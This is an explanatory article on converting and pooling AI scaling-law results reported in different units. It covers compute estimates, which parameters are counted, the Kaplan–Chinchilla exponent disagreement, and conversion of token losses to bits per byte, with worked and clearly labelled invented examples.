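# Pooling AI scaling results that are reported in different units

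## What scaling results report and why they do not line up

Scaling laws are empirical relations between the resources used to train an AI model and the model's performance. Developers use them to choose how large a model to train on a given budget, and forecasters use them to estimate what a larger or later model will be able to do. Most studies cover a modest range of sizes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers and found only 13 with a model above two billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Pooling results from many sources could cover a wider range, but it is hard because the sources differ in what they count and in the units they use. In 15 of the 51 papers, the researchers never explain how they counted parameters or compute.

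### Scale, loss and the standard formula

Researchers measure scale in several ways. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training tokens (D) are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that the model processes during training, repeats included. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb ties the three together:

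C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate to study how transformer language models improve with size. The estimate is only approximate. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.76 × 10^23.

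These studies usually measure performance by loss (L). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, on the right token.

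Many scaling results take the form of a power law, y = ax^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b log x, so on logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope b. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about −0.050 when the compute is allocated well. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, from any starting point on the line.

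The line must eventually bend because text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero. Subtracting the floor straightens the curve again, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, but the slope is still a local fit that can differ between experimental regimes. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, divides the typical curve into a stretch near random guessing, a power-law stretch and a plateau at the floor. A slope fitted to the power-law stretch predicts loss poorly in the other two.

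Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the floor into a formula that has since become standard:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor of the text would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and it would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, D. Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of many training runs.

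*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the original fitted constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With Gopher's size and token count, the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 = 1.967. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. For Chinchilla the formula gives 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.920. The predicted loss is lower because the data term falls by 0.079 while the size term rises by only 0.032. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test the team ran.

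Many pairs of N and D use up the same budget C, and the compute-optimal pair is the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of various sizes at each. At every budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because small models had too few parameters and large ones were trained on too few tokens. The team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Pearce and Song attribute this disagreement largely to which parameters each team counted.

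Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is an often misused rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is the right ratio only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a small one on far more tokens, so two runs with identical compute can have quite different losses. Anyone who places a run on a scaling curve by its compute alone is assuming that its developer was aiming for the lowest training loss.

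### Ladders, released models and trends over time

A scaling ladder is a set of models that one team trains by one recipe at several sizes. Kaplan and Hoffmann both used ladders, and Hoffmann's had more than 400 models. A ladder is the right evidence for predicting what a given recipe would yield at a different scale, but it covers a limited range of sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their laws to models of up to 16 billion parameters and had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, with no runs at intermediate scales.

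Comparisons across released models rely on whatever developers have published, and they address a different question, which is how much better existing models with more compute perform. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, adjusting for release period and developer. Ten times the compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, which would take a model from 40% to just under 60%.

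Models scatter widely around that line. Even after the adjustments, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute. In response to this kind of scatter, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the average. Their curve therefore describes the score a good developer can reach with a given amount of compute. For 10^24 FLOP, it gives 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The two analyses use much the same kind of data, but their slopes mean different things.

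Families of released models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, differ in how they scale and do not always scale the way ladders do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that capability rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute within a family, but each family has its own slope and intercept. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models have more parameters but the same number of training tokens. When they corrected for the resulting departure from compute-optimal training, a single slope fitted their two model families better.

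Trends over time plot a measure against the date and show how fast the frontier is moving, with all causes of progress combined. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a 50% success rate, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For the period since 2023 alone, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days on its newer set of tasks and 165 days on the older one, so the estimated trend depends on the task set as well as on the models.

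### Why one slope cannot stand in for another

The units alone rule out a direct swap, since loss per tenfold increase in compute and task length per year are different quantities. Suppose, however, that someone has a trend in time horizon and a trend in compute and divides one by the other to get the return to compute. This looks reasonable and goes wrong in an instructive way. Whitfill and colleagues derive the relation

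growth in time horizon = s × (growth in compute + growth in algorithms)

where s is the slope of time horizon against compute with the algorithms held fixed, both on logarithmic scales. That s is what a ladder would measure. The growth in algorithms is the yearly gain in what developers get out of each unit of compute.

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth in compute is 0.70. Dividing gives a slope of 0.80. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times per year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and adding this to compute growth lowers the slope to 0.56/1.24, or 0.45. A tenfold larger run of the same recipe would multiply the time horizon by 6.3 with the first slope and by 2.8 with the second. They derived the 3.5 from the same theory and from slopes within two model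 families, so 0.45 is not an independent measurement. Still, the example shows how large an error leaving out algorithmic progress can cause.

The relation also assumes that compute and algorithms are separable, which is disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of transformers and the Chinchilla-style rebalancing of parameters and data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale. If that is right, some of the apparent algorithmic progress would not have appeared without larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and treats the usual method as misspecified. That method credits algorithms with whatever growth compute does not explain.

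A time trend can also change without a change in compute growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR review of internal data at the AI developer Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. But an estimate of the return to compute based on the earlier trend would not have predicted the change.

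Converting a ladder result into a time trend raises the same difficulty. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) holds the scaling exponent fixed and varies only how fast efficiency doubles, and its curves of loss over calendar time spread apart. A ladder slope also cannot stand in for a slope across released models, because developers change the recipe along with the scale. Mertens and colleagues found that shared technical progress alone was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period they studied. Without their adjustment for release date, a line fitted to the same models would have included some of that progress in the effect of size.

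### From four reports to one table

The four reports below are invented, but each is of a kind that turns up in practice.

| Report | Scale as reported | Performance as reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 petaFLOP/s-days | Loss of 2.1 nats per token |
| B | 3 million GPU-hours | 61% on a multiple-choice exam |
| C | 40 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Loss of 2.9 bits per token |
| D | "More than 10^25 FLOP" | Time horizon of 50 minutes |

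Report A's compute is the easiest to convert. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the run took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. For C, the rule of thumb gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. C's loss is slightly lower than A's once converted from bits to nats (2.9 × 0.693 = 2.0), although the reported figure is higher. C also used 50 tokens per parameter, well away from the compute-optimal ratio, so the same compute could probably have reached a lower loss.

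Report B gives a training time on unnamed chips. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second, the run comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, which is above the bound in D. Real training runs never reach full speed. At 40% of full speed, B comes to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the bound, so the comparison depends on a percentage the report doesn't state. Report D gives only a lower bound, so it has no value to convert. Such bounds are common in real data. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes counts of notable models above given compute thresholds.

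Because of these problems, the analyst first settles on a question, which determines which reports belong together. Someone who wants to know how far loss would fall if a recipe ran at ten times the scale can use A and C, provided that each comes with the rest of its ladder. Reports B and D have no loss figure, so they could be used only with some further link between loss and other measures. For a question about time horizons in two years, D is the relevant report and A is nearly useless.

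The next step is to convert the results to common units. Partial reports such as D can be handled after that, because D's bound means little until the other values are on the same scale. Fitting a model makes sense only after both steps. The forecast comes last and includes any uncertainty left from the earlier steps.

All of this is easier to do, and to undo, with a table that keeps each reported figure on its own row. Report A's compute would look like this (the details are again invented):

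| Column | Entry for report A |
|---|---|
| Value as reported | 2,000 |
| Unit | petaFLOP/s-days |
| What was counted | Pre-training only, without embedding parameters |
| Source | Technical paper, main results table, p. 7 |
| Converted value | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, if the 2,000 is a figure rounded to the nearest thousand |

The table keeps the reported value after conversion because the conversion may change. If the analyst later learns that A's developer left out a second training phase, the correction starts from the reported 2,000. The source column should give both the document's title and the place within it, since a single paper can contain two values for one quantity. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues project in a table that a compute-optimal model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP, but give 4.41 × 10^24 in the text beside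 it. The uncertainty entry covers only uncertainty about the reported figure, which for A comes from rounding. The fit handles any differences between A's training recipe and those of other developers.

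## Converting parameter counts

Researchers who report a model's size do not all count the same parameters. The disputed parameters are a small share of a large model but often most of a small one, so the choice of what to count bends a scaling curve at its lower end and changes the fitted exponent. This is part of the reason Kaplan and Chinchilla disagree about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

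### Total, non-embedding and active parameters

A language model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's width, d, so a vocabulary of v tokens takes v × d parameters. After the last layer, an output matrix of the same size scores every possible next token. Some developers use one matrix for both jobs, and others train two.

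Total parameter counts include the input and output embedding matrices. Non-embedding counts include only the layers in between, which have about 12ld² parameters in a standard transformer with l layers of width d. The smallest model in the Chinchilla study had 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. Its layers have 25.17 million parameters and the embedding matrix shared by its input and output has 16.47 million, so embeddings make up 40% of the total. In the study's largest model, with 47 layers and a width of 5,120, they make up about 1%.

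*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman et al., 2024) uses an intermediate count that includes the output matrix but not the input table. Looking up a row in the input table takes almost no arithmetic, while the output matrix is used in a multiplication for every token, so this count is the right N for C ≈ 6ND.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. The active parameter count covers the parameters that process any one token, and it determines the training compute. Neither the active count nor the total count places such a model on a curve fitted to ordinary models. Hoffmann and colleagues describe these designs as having a large effective size for relatively little compute, so it is safest to record both counts and fit a separate intercept for mixture-of-experts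 models.

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because models of different depths then fell on one line. When they included embeddings, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. Pearce and Song recommend including embeddings, partly because they learn useful facts about language as well as translating tokens into numbers. Hoffmann's formula also uses total counts, which makes them the more convenient common unit.

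### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers disagree on how fast the compute-optimal model size N grows with training compute C. In N ∝ C^a, Kaplan's a is 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. Chinchilla's a is 0.50, so model size and token count should both grow by a factor of 3.2.

Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's results and asked what Kaplan would have concluded from them. They first needed a way to move between the two counts. If developers make models deeper in proportion to their width, the layers grow as d³ while the embeddings grow only as d, so the embeddings grow as the cube root of the layers. Fitting this to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study gave

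N_total = N_nonemb + 47,491 × N_nonemb^(1/3)

If embedding parameters are estimated as 47,500 times the cube root of the non-embedding count, they add 10.2 million to a model with 10^7 non-embedding parameters, which about doubles its size. For a model with 10^9 non-embedding parameters, they add 47.5 million, or about 5%.

They then put this expression into Hoffmann's loss formula, counted compute as 6 × N_nonemb × D, and solved for the best model size at each compute budget. The best size is no longer a power law in compute, so its slope on logarithmic axes, which they call a local scaling coefficient, varies along the curve. The last column below uses their equation with the constants from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658).

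| Non-embedding parameters | Added by embeddings | Total | Local exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 4.7 million | 5.7 million | 0.96 |
| 10^7 | 10.2 million | 20.2 million | 0.85 |
| 10^8 | 22.0 million | 122 million | 0.61 |
| 10^9 | 47.5 million | 1.05 billion | 0.54 |
| 10^10 | 102 million | 10.1 billion | 0.52 |

In total parameters, the exponent is 0.51 at every size. Two effects raise it in the table. First, models seem to grow faster when the count leaves out embeddings, which make up a larger share of small models. Going from 10^7 to 10^9 non-embedding parameters is a 100-fold increase, but only a 52-fold increase in total parameters. Relabelling Chinchilla's optimal models this way would raise the exponent over that range only from 0.51 to 0.55. The rest of the increase comes from the budget. If embedding compute isn't counted, small models get more tokens for the same nominal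 budget and look better than they are, so the apparent optimum at low budgets shifts towards smaller models. Including this effect as well raises the exponent over the same range to 0.63.

Kaplan's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across that range and fitted a single power law to the best of them. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

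One weakness of the simulation is that it uses a formula fitted to models of at least 44 million parameters for models with as few as 790. The formula is also inaccurate near the edges of its own data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that its predicted loss is off by several percent where N and D are most out of proportion, because it adds a size term to a data term with no interaction between them. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, as Kaplan's formula does, cut extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

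Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 in total parameters and 0.74 in non-embedding parameters, so the choice of which parameters to count can by itself produce a gap of the right size. But the models were tiny and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so embeddings probably made up most of their parameters. That makes the runs weak evidence of how much of the gap counting would explain at a hundred million parameters.

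In later replications, the exponent for parameters depends on whether the count includes the vocabulary matrices. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained models with 58 million to 1.04 billion total parameters, whose neurons pass on only on-or-off signals. Vocabulary matrices made up between 15% and 67% of each model. From one set of runs, they found an exponent of 0.75 without those matrices, 0.62 with the output matrix and 0.56 with both. The 0.56 is uncertain, since it ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 when they dropped one compute budget at a time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar shift for transformers with only two layers. Parameters and data grow nearly equally when embeddings are counted, and the exponent for parameters is 0.74 when they are not.

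### Two other explanations

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different reason when they published. Kaplan's team trained every model on the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured losses partway through. A schedule built for 130 billion tokens keeps the rate too high for a run that stops much earlier, so the loss at that point is worse than a run scheduled for that length would reach. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that most of Kaplan's models were small and that the curve of best loss against compute bends slightly.

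"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives good evidence that the learning-rate schedule affects loss: a schedule that overshot the length of the run by more than 25% noticeably hurt performance. The paper also compares two models trained with 10^21 FLOP. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size the paper's own law recommended, beat the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's law recommended. This comparison supports the paper's advice on allocation but leaves open why Kaplan's exponent was higher, because a schedule can raise every loss without moving the optimum.

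Porian and colleagues tested this directly with more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 to 901 million parameters at roughly Kaplan's scale of compute. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time, on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output matrix counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
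| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser settings tuned by model size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Their starting point is higher than 0.73 because they reproduced the 0.88 exponent that Kaplan's team measured at a fixed batch size (the amount of text per training step). Kaplan's team then adjusted for the fixed batch size and published 0.73.

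Warm-up is the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, which could be longer than the best run for a small model. Small models therefore had to train for longer than they should have, which made the optimal model size grow too steeply with compute. The fixed batch size also hurt small models by leaving them only a few hundred training steps.

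Matching the decay schedule to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches Chinchilla's value with no decay. These results contradict Hoffmann's schedule explanation. So does Pearce and Song's small experiment, in which giving each model several run lengths, each with a matching schedule, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, while the schedule explanation predicts a fall.

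The two accounts agree more about parameter counting than they appear to. Porian and colleagues attribute 0.13 to 0.17 of the gap to the uncounted output matrix, the largest single step in their table. When they tuned the optimiser settings but kept Kaplan's count and warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.717. So with a tuned optimiser, the count and the warm-up together account for about 0.22, nearly all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to the count, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models, and list warm-up among several differences that they expect to matter less. Porian's split is the better guide at the scales where people train scaling ladders, because it comes from training runs of that size.

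Converting the parameter counts in an older paper removes only part of the bias in its exponent, because conversion can't correct for a bad warm-up or a poorly chosen batch size. Both problems shrink as models grow, so an exponent from runs of a few million parameters deserves less weight than one from runs of a few billion.

### The exponents for loss

A second pair of exponents seems to clash even more. Kaplan's loss falls with compute as C^−0.057, and Chinchilla's as C^−0.178 with Epoch AI's constants or C^−0.155 with the original ones. (The 0.050 quoted earlier for Kaplan is adjusted for batch size.) But Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss, L, while Chinchilla's applies to L − E, the part above the floor, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also points out.

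Kaplan's exponent is the slope of Chinchilla's law over one stretch of the curve. If L − E is proportional to C^−γ, where E is the loss floor, then the slope of L against C on logarithmic axes is −γ × (L − E)/L, which is −γ times the share of the loss that is still reducible. With E = 1.817 and γ = 0.178, the slope is −0.070 at a loss of 3.0 nats, −0.057 at 2.67 and −0.016 at 2.0.

Pearce and Song checked this by fitting Kaplan's floorless form to their simulated small models, with embeddings uncounted. They got 0.069 and 0.066 under the two sets of constants, much closer to 0.057 than to 0.178 but still somewhat high. The floorless line fitted well over Kaplan's range, which may be why his team chose it.

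The floorless law fails under extrapolation. In an invented example, the two laws have the same slope at a run with a loss of 2.67 nats. With ten times the compute, the floorless law predicts 2.34 and the law with a floor predicts 2.38, a difference that would be easy to miss. With a thousand times the compute, they predict 1.80 and 2.07, and 1.80 is already below the floor.

The floor also affects exponents for model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits six models of the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out E changed the size exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. Subtracting E from published losses and fitting a straight line to the remainder works only if E is known very accurately, because near the floor a small error in E is a large share of L − E.

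E, the estimated loss floor, is a fitted constant, so a different kind of model can score below it. Saunders and colleagues estimated a floor of about 2.7 nats for their spiking models, but an ordinary transformer they trained on the same text had already reached 2.67. An analyst should therefore take E and the exponent from the same paper.

### Which counting errors change a slope

Most parameter counts in a pooled table will be slightly wrong, but only some of the errors matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) examines a table in the Chinchilla paper that lists the parameter counts and dimensions of 50 models. It recomputes the counts from the dimensions with the standard formula, and all 50 differ from the published figures, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at worst. A formula with five attention matrices per layer, instead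 of the four in a standard transformer, matches 44 of the 50. Nobody outside the original team can say for certain which counts were used in the original fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with the published counts, the standard counts and the five-matrix counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, because the counts differed by about the same percentage at every model size.

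They then damaged the counts on purpose in four ways and refitted each time.

Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor c changes the intercept of the fit but not the exponent. In tests with factors from a thousandth to a thousand, A changed to about A × c^α and α stayed the same. Doubling every count would raise A by about 27%. The best number of tokens per parameter also changes, but by the same factor at every compute budget.

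Adding a constant to every parameter count changes the fitted exponent. In one test, where the smallest model had 42 million parameters, α rose steadily from 0.199 to 0.481 and E rose from 1.565 to 1.897 as the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million. For example, going from 42 to 84 million parameters is a doubling, but adding 40 million to each count makes it a step from 82 to 124 million, a factor of 1.5. The loss falls by the same amount over a shorter distance on the logarithmic axis, so the line looks steeper. Embeddings behave somewhat like an added constant because they grow only as the cube root of the rest of the model. A larger α lowers the allocation exponent, β/(α + β), which is why counting embeddings brings Kaplan's 0.73 down.

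A percentage error in parameter counts that grows with model size also changes the fitted exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the counts around their average by raising them to a power s, which changed the exponent from α to α/s. With s = 1.1, the count for a model ten times the average size is 26% too high, the count for one a tenth of the average size is 21% too low, and α falls by 9%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then drifts with the compute budget when it should stay roughly constant.

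Random noise mainly widens the intervals. At high noise levels, A and α became almost impossible to estimate, and the 80% interval for the best ratio of tokens to parameters became about ten times wider. Noise also slightly lowered the estimate of α, and the same effect appears when fitting results from many sources.

The first of these rules needs a qualification when ladders come from several teams, because a factor is harmless only if it is the same for every run in the fit. Suppose one ladder's true centre is 10^8 parameters and another's is 10^10, but the second team reports twice the true counts. The slope within each ladder is still right, but the reported centres are 2.3 orders of magnitude apart instead of 2.0. If a single line is fitted through both ladders, the part of its slope that comes from comparing them is 13% too shallow. Giving each source its own intercept removes this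 error.

### When researchers do not say what they counted

The aim is a total count for every run, with a note of how the analyst got it.

1. Recompute the counts from the architecture, if the researchers give the number of layers, the width and the vocabulary size. Work out the non-embedding count, the count with one vocabulary matrix and the count with two, and see which is nearest to the published figure. If a paper gave "25 million parameters" for the smallest Chinchilla model, the match with 25.17 million would settle it. Given the 15% mismatches in Chinchilla's own table, this works only if the candidates are further apart than that.

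2. If the architecture is missing but the training compute and token count are there, divide the compute by 6D. The result is the parameter count that went into the compute figure, which is usually, though not always, the one in the size column. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their detailed operation counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, so the test cannot separate two readings that differ by less than about 10%. With a vocabulary like Chinchilla's, that rules it out above roughly 300 million non-embedding parameters.

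3. Failing that, see whose method the researchers followed. Pearce and Song sorted ten earlier scaling studies and found that seven used non-embedding counts or compute, as Kaplan did, and three used total parameters. This is weak evidence, worth using only to decide which reading to treat as the main one.

4. If the question is still open, convert under both readings and keep both results. The constant 47,491 holds for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For others it is (v + h) × (d/(12l))^(1/3), where h is the context length if the model learns position embeddings and zero otherwise. Kaplan's models had 50,257 tokens and a learned context of 1,024, which gives about 76,000. A vocabulary of 128,000 gives 190,000, and a separate output matrix doubles that.

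5. Convert every run in the ladder, and convert its compute by the same factor if the researchers calculated it as 6ND from the smaller count. Then refit. Adjusting a published exponent directly does not work, because the best model at each budget also changes when the definition of the budget does.

Changing the unit of compute is simpler, since it multiplies every value by the same number. Kaplan's rule for the best model size is about 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 with C in petaFLOP/s-days. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* restates it as 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 with C in FLOP, which changes the coefficient but not the exponent. Both versions exclude embeddings from C, so using total compute would give a model size that is too large.

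The difference between total and non-embedding counts matters more for small models. An invented ladder might run from 5 million to 500 million "parameters" with no further explanation. If those figures are totals, the largest model is 100 times the smallest. If they are non-embedding counts, the totals run from 13 million to 538 million, a factor of 41, and a size exponent fitted to the totals would be about a quarter higher than one fitted to the reported figures. For report C in the earlier table, with its 40 billion parameters, embeddings would add 0.4% with Chinchilla's vocabulary and about 3% with a 128,000-token vocabulary and a separate output matrix. Both are less than the error in 6ND.

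## Converting token counts and losses

Two teams that each train on a trillion tokens may have used very different amounts of text, because developers split text into tokens differently. The way text is split also changes the loss, which is an average per token. Converting token counts to bytes and losses to loss per byte puts them in common units, because the number of bytes depends only on the text.

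### From tokens to bytes

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Vocabulary sizes differ widely. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 32,768 for Mistral Large 2.

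An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, measured an average of 4.57 bytes per token for Llama 3's tokenizer on plain English. A character-level tokenizer averaged 1.01, and SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words, averaged 6.16. A trillion tokens of English could therefore be anything from 1.0 to 6.2 trillion bytes. The conversion is

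bytes = tokens × bytes per token

The second factor depends on the text as well as the tokenizer. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) notes that code usually compresses better than English prose and non-Latin scripts compress worse. A figure measured on English is therefore wrong for a training set that is half code.

A rule of thumb stated in tokens for one tokenizer does not hold for another. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained about 1,300 models with several tokenizers and found that the best amount of English training text was always close to 60 bytes per non-embedding parameter. That is 59 tokens per parameter for the character-level tokenizer, 13 for Llama 3's and 10 for SuperBPE. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer its developers used.

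### From loss per token to bits per byte

A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model with fewer guesses to make, but each guess is harder. Its loss per token is therefore higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this effect. In the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses, the formula is equivalent to

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

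Dividing a loss in nats per token by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. In an invented example, one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token at 4.0 bytes per token, and another has 2.2 nats at 4.5 bytes. The first comes to 0.721 bits per byte and the second to 0.705, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts the text better. If a paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, the analyst first takes its natural logarithm.

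The bytes per token in this formula must come from the evaluation text, while the figure for converting a token count comes from the training text, so a run can need both figures.

Small errors in bytes per token can change how models compare. In the earlier table of invented reports, A had a loss of 2.1 nats and C had 2.0, so A would overtake C if its tokenizer averaged 6% more bytes per token. Among the models Limisiewicz and colleagues trained with Llama 3's tokenizer, the best result fell from 0.946 to 0.848 bits per byte, about 10%, as compute rose 20-fold. A 10% error in bytes per token can therefore shift a comparison as much as a 20-fold difference in compute.

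If the tokenizer is public, the analyst can run it on the evaluation text and count the tokens. If a report does not name its tokenizer, the analyst can only give a range. Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate that byte-pair encoding gives between 3 and 4.5 bytes per token, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token converts to between 0.64 and 0.96 bits per byte. That range is too wide to rank the model against others, but a ladder with an unknown tokenizer is still useful for its slope. The conversion divides every loss in the ladder by the same number, which shrinks E, A and B but does not change α or β. Converting D to bytes changes B again, but not β.

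### Whether bits per byte is neutral between tokenizers

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats bits per byte as directly comparable across tokenizers, because tokenization doesn't change the number of bytes in the raw text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree. They consider an untrained model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is log₂ V bits per token, so its bits per byte is log₂ V divided by bytes per token. A bigger vocabulary raises both log₂ V and bytes per token, but at different rates, so the score changes with vocabulary size even though the model has learned nothing. The score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text and 504 on Hindi.

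The table below shows the results of their formula for three of the tokenizers that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, alongside the scores of the best trained models. All scores are in bits per byte.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Untrained | Trained, 10^20 FLOP | Trained, 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 148,000 | 1.01 | 17.0 | 1.052 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 4.57 | 3.71 | 0.946 | 0.848 |
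| SuperBPE | 200,000 | 6.16 | 2.86 | 0.953 | 0.858 |

Before training, a model using SuperBPE scores 0.85 bits per byte better than one using Llama 3's tokenizer, but after training it scores slightly worse. Schaeffer and Koyejo are right that bits per byte measures a model and its tokenizer together, but the gap between untrained models is a poor guide to the gap between trained ones, which is about 1% here. That is small enough for pooling, and a separate intercept for each study can account for it.

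Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, which limits what a difference in scores means. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network that another team had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Across those models, bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

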